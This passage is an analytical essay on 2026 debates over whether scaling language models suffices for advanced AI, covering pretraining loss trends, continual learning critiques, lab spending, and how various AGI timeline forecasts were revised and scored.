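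Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who made the strongest recent case for scaling in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that prompting and reinforcement learning then draw them out. He matches abilities to levels of loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code:

- At about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation.
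- At about 0.91, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning.
- At about 0.76, a model began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

Pachocki concedes that learning to reason at length doesn't reduce a model's loss, though it greatly increases what the model can do. He could still explain Kaplan's figures, because training GPT-4o to reason might have achieved little if its pretraining had been much weaker. Pretraining and reinforcement learning would then be complements, and the dispute would be about which of them currently limits progress.

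The answer may have changed during 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter essay, points out that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI helping with the work.

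OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 in November. If the loss of its models keeps falling at the new rate, one will reach 0.70 in about 11 weeks, but at the old rate it would take more than 17 months. The new rate is based on only a few models. According to the newsletter essay, Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's capability scores had not accelerated nearly as much as the fall in loss.

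Neither chief scientist is neutral, since Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan prefers limits based on several measures, including tests of finished models. Both companies would have to obey any limit they agreed on. Still, publishing these figures helps competitors, so the figures are better evidence than an ordinary prediction of success. Existing training methods seem to be still producing large gains, which supports the scaling view for at least the next few models.

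### People who think something is missing

In August 2026, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* described continual learning as a missing capacity that could lead to a significantly different kind of intelligence. Agents still relied on stored notes and sometimes brought up irrelevant ones. Claude, for example, would use its memory system to end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search. The long-term goal described in the essay is an AI remote worker that learns every day, perhaps by updating its weights at night.

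Pathways AI doubts that reinforcement learning will supply the rest. Developers have worked hard to make its benefits carry over to tasks that a computer can't easily grade but, by this account, models still have worse judgement than an intern in many parts of software engineering. The agents that wrote rejected conference papers had a similar weakness.

Patel gives a reason to expect uneven progress. Agents have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website. He thinks they lag partly because a developer can't send a thousand copies of a model through the same Amazon checkout without being blocked. Companies instead build imitations of Gmail or Slack, which takes a lot of labour. He acknowledges other causes, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

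He also gives the optimists' reply to the complaint that models may need a million times as much experience as people do. They say a developer pays for that training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. As with other advance training, this argument is less convincing for one company's habits than for skills that many customers share.

In 2024, OpenAI used a five-level ladder of AI progress that placed agency directly after reasoning. The levels were chatbots, reasoners, agents that act for a user, innovators that help with invention, and organisations, meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Developers did turn to long-running agents in 2025 and 2026, but the stages have overlapped. OpenAI's mathematics model is arguably an innovator already, while people still step in on many of the day-long research tasks given to OpenAI's agents. The ladder has no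 level for lasting memory or a body.

### Researchers who want a different kind of learner

Richard Sutton estimates that language models are about a quarter of intelligence, because he considers learning and having a goal central to a mind. The figure is an opinion, since he doesn't describe any measurement behind it. He told Sequoia Capital that "all learning is continual", and that researchers need the phrase "continual learning" only because they have come to treat learning as a separate phase that ends. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

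Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, called 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and said the field was returning to an age of research "just with big computers". His reason, quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, is that the scale is already very large. He has also agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle.

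Yann LeCun said before he left Meta in 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". He objects to what language models learn to predict. Most of the detail in a video, such as the exact movement of every leaf, is irrelevant to what happens next. His alternative, called JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts how the summary will change. An agent could use such a world model to predict the results of several actions before choosing one. A robot using one version moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend this to longer plans and non-physical work.

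Transformer uses driving as an example of inefficient learning. The article's writer passed her test after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, or nearly 7 million hours at 30 miles an hour. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a learner driver has already spent years watching how people and objects move, and Waymo's total includes ordinary paid trips. But even after a hundredfold correction, Waymo's total would be more than 1,000 times the writer's.

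All three researchers have founded companies that depend on their view being right. Sutton and LeCun have also held versions of their views for decades, so their investments are weak evidence about recent results. Sutskever's opinion is more informative because he built his reputation on the power of scale and then changed his emphasis.

Later events support only part of what he said. Pretraining sped up again in 2026, so the current kind of model was not exhausted. But Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability in recent years, and Pachocki also partly credits research. This looks much like an age of research with big computers, except that the research has so far improved language models more than it has replaced them.

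### Where the money goes

Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. It has also signed at least $518 billion in long-term commitments for cloud services, computing and infrastructure, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026). That is more than a hundred times its 2025 revenue. Nicholas Marwell, a technical leader at the company, says the reason is that each further unit of intelligence may be worth exponentially more than the last. He says software that completes a line of code is now worth almost nothing, but agents that write whole programs have replaced it, and AI that makes scientific discoveries may come next.

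Companies trying to build a different kind of learning system have much less money. Their bets are in the billions, according to a headline in Transformer, but even $10 billion would be less than 2% of what Anthropic alone has committed.

A data centre can train a larger language model, but it can also run agents for days, simulate robots or train a new kind of learner. The commitments therefore don't show that informed people favour the scaling view by fifty to one. They show that Anthropic expects to need enormous amounts of computing whatever form progress takes, partly because it expects more customers to use its models.

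Most of the money isn't going to pretraining runs of the present size either. Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million, well under a thousandth of $518 billion. Even if the assumed price were wrong by a factor of ten, most of the money would still be going elsewhere. Kaplan says developers also need a lot of computing for experiments, generated training data and reinforcement learning.

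Anthropic's leaders give different impressions of how large future training runs will be. Marwell suggests that a single run could cost between $10 billion and $1 trillion, while Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. Marwell had a reason to emphasise high costs, because he was explaining why companies must be able to recover their investment when rivals copy their models cheaply. Kaplan was arguing that regulators shouldn't rely on limits on computing, so he had a reason to emphasise how little computing a developer might need.

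Anthropic also runs thousands of training environments, according to 机器之心. Spending on them is just as ambiguous, because a company may be paying for separate skills or for one general skill.

Small budgets for alternatives don't show that experts have rejected them, because a new learning method needs only a few researchers and modest experiments until it works, and a data centre after that. Large developers also investigate alternatives. Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world", so its budget can't all be counted as spending on language models. A breakdown of computing by purpose would be better evidence, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three measures for the public to track.

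### Forecasts with an answer built in

Forecasters often seem to disagree about dates when they really disagree about what is missing. The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Its original method extends METR's time horizon until it reaches the length of task that such a system would need to complete:

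months remaining = D × log₂(H / h)

Here h is the present horizon, H the required horizon, and D the number of months the horizon takes to double. Simple extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, gives these dates.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
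| Three working years | Early 2029 | Early 2030 |

The forecasters faced similar choices. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one and his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The table only approximates their method, because they require an 80% success rate instead of 50%, and their model allows growth to speed up.

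A forecaster who starts from a list of missing abilities can accept the same data and still predict a later date. Ege Erdil's essays take this approach, listing abilities that AI must still unlock in turn. Suppose that larger pretraining runs, long reasoning and sustained agency count as three abilities unlocked since 2020, or about one every two years. If an automated coder also needs lasting learning and better judgement, and these arrive at the same rate, it would come around 2030, and a worker that also needs a dexterous body would come around 2032. These dates depend heavily on how the forecaster divides up abilities and on the assumption that they arrive one at a time.

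The extrapolator can accept that AI still lacks some capacities. Past growth in the time horizon already includes inventions such as reasoning models, and the extrapolator assumes that similar inventions will keep arriving on time. The list-maker expects growth to slow if one is late. For example, a task that takes a person a year may require much more learning on the job than one that takes 12 hours. The data so far can't show whether the trend will continue from 12-hour tasks to year-long ones.

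The AI Futures forecasters recognise this weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it isn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other methods in August. One extrapolates company revenue. The other, which they prefer, starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work u times as fast with AI, the forecasters estimate how quickly the gain, u − 1, doubles.

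Suppose that engineers now work 1.5 times as fast (u = 1.5), that u − 1 doubles every six months, and that an automated coder would make them 9 times as fast. Then u − 1 must grow from 0.5 to 8, which takes four doublings, or two years. These numbers are invented, but they show why this method can give a different date from the time horizon even when both are applied to the same models. The method also doesn't identify the source of the speed-up, since a better model and a better memory would both raise u.

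In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier on 10 November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to replace its whole human research staff, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. They changed their forecasts because METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress was five months ahead of the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*.

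Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter essay, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating it as the expected outcome. It also lists Patel, a leading critic of present methods, among those who came to expect faster progress after METR's report.

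The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave much later dates. In its survey of April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050, or 2047 among forecasters with outstanding records. But to count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a company could automate its AI research well before any system met that standard. The survey also predates METR's report, so the panel's dates could have changed since.

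Google DeepMind researchers avoid choosing one route. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider how AI might progress from human level to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. They describe four routes:

- scaling up existing methods
- new kinds of AI system
- large groups of cooperating agents
- AI that improves AI

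Their routes can happen together, and the first three roughly match the scaling view, the new-learner view and one form of added capacity. To estimate yearly growth in effective compute, they multiply the gains from hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithms (3 times), then round the result down from 11.25 to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years, but they accept that present methods could still reach their limits by the end of the decade. They leave out robotics, so their routes are little help in judging whether embodiment comes next.

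### Forecasts that have come due

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt compared one of his own expectations with that year's progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). He had seen reasonably good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was instead perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than in the fast scenario. That scenario was still closer to the truth than the view that reinforcement learning had stalled by August.

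AI Futures made the opposite error during 2026. Its timelines shortened in April, slightly in August and a lot in November. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should find it hard to predict the direction of their next revision, so three revisions in the same direction suggest that the group was reacting too slowly, though they could also be bad luck. The newsletter essay similarly criticises forecasters in general, saying that many of the November changes should have come months earlier.

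Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told people to expect that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. This is the most relevant prediction, but he gave no test for "satisfying", so whether it comes true depends on the standard used to judge it.

| Standard for "solved" | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents keep useful notes between jobs | Partly met |
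| A widely used product improves for months by updating its weights from its work | No public example |
| A system finds its own lessons in new experience and keeps its old knowledge | Not publicly demonstrated |

The weakest standard is close to a forecast in *When Memories Get Good* that continual learning based on notes would become "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027. Agents now use notes on long projects, but the complaints from Pathways AI show that they were still retrieving the wrong ones as late as August. The strongest standard comes from Bing Liu, the textbook author, who says a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories.

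The middle standard fits Douglas's words best. A fair test would give an agent three months of work in one company, then compare it with a fresh copy that has the same notes. If the experienced agent did clearly better on new tasks there, and no worse on unrelated ones, it would have learned something that the notes didn't contain. No company has published such a result, though Anthropic may have achieved one privately. Unless a company publishes one before the end of December, Douglas's prediction will have failed by this standard.

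Douglas also predicted that robotics would start "working much, much faster than people expect". General models did make surprising progress with robots in 2026, especially in simulation, but he didn't say what people expected, so nobody can score the claim fairly. Patel's June 2025 forecast is easier to assess. He thought continual learning would remain a major obstacle for at least a few years, and after 18 months he hasn't been proved wrong.
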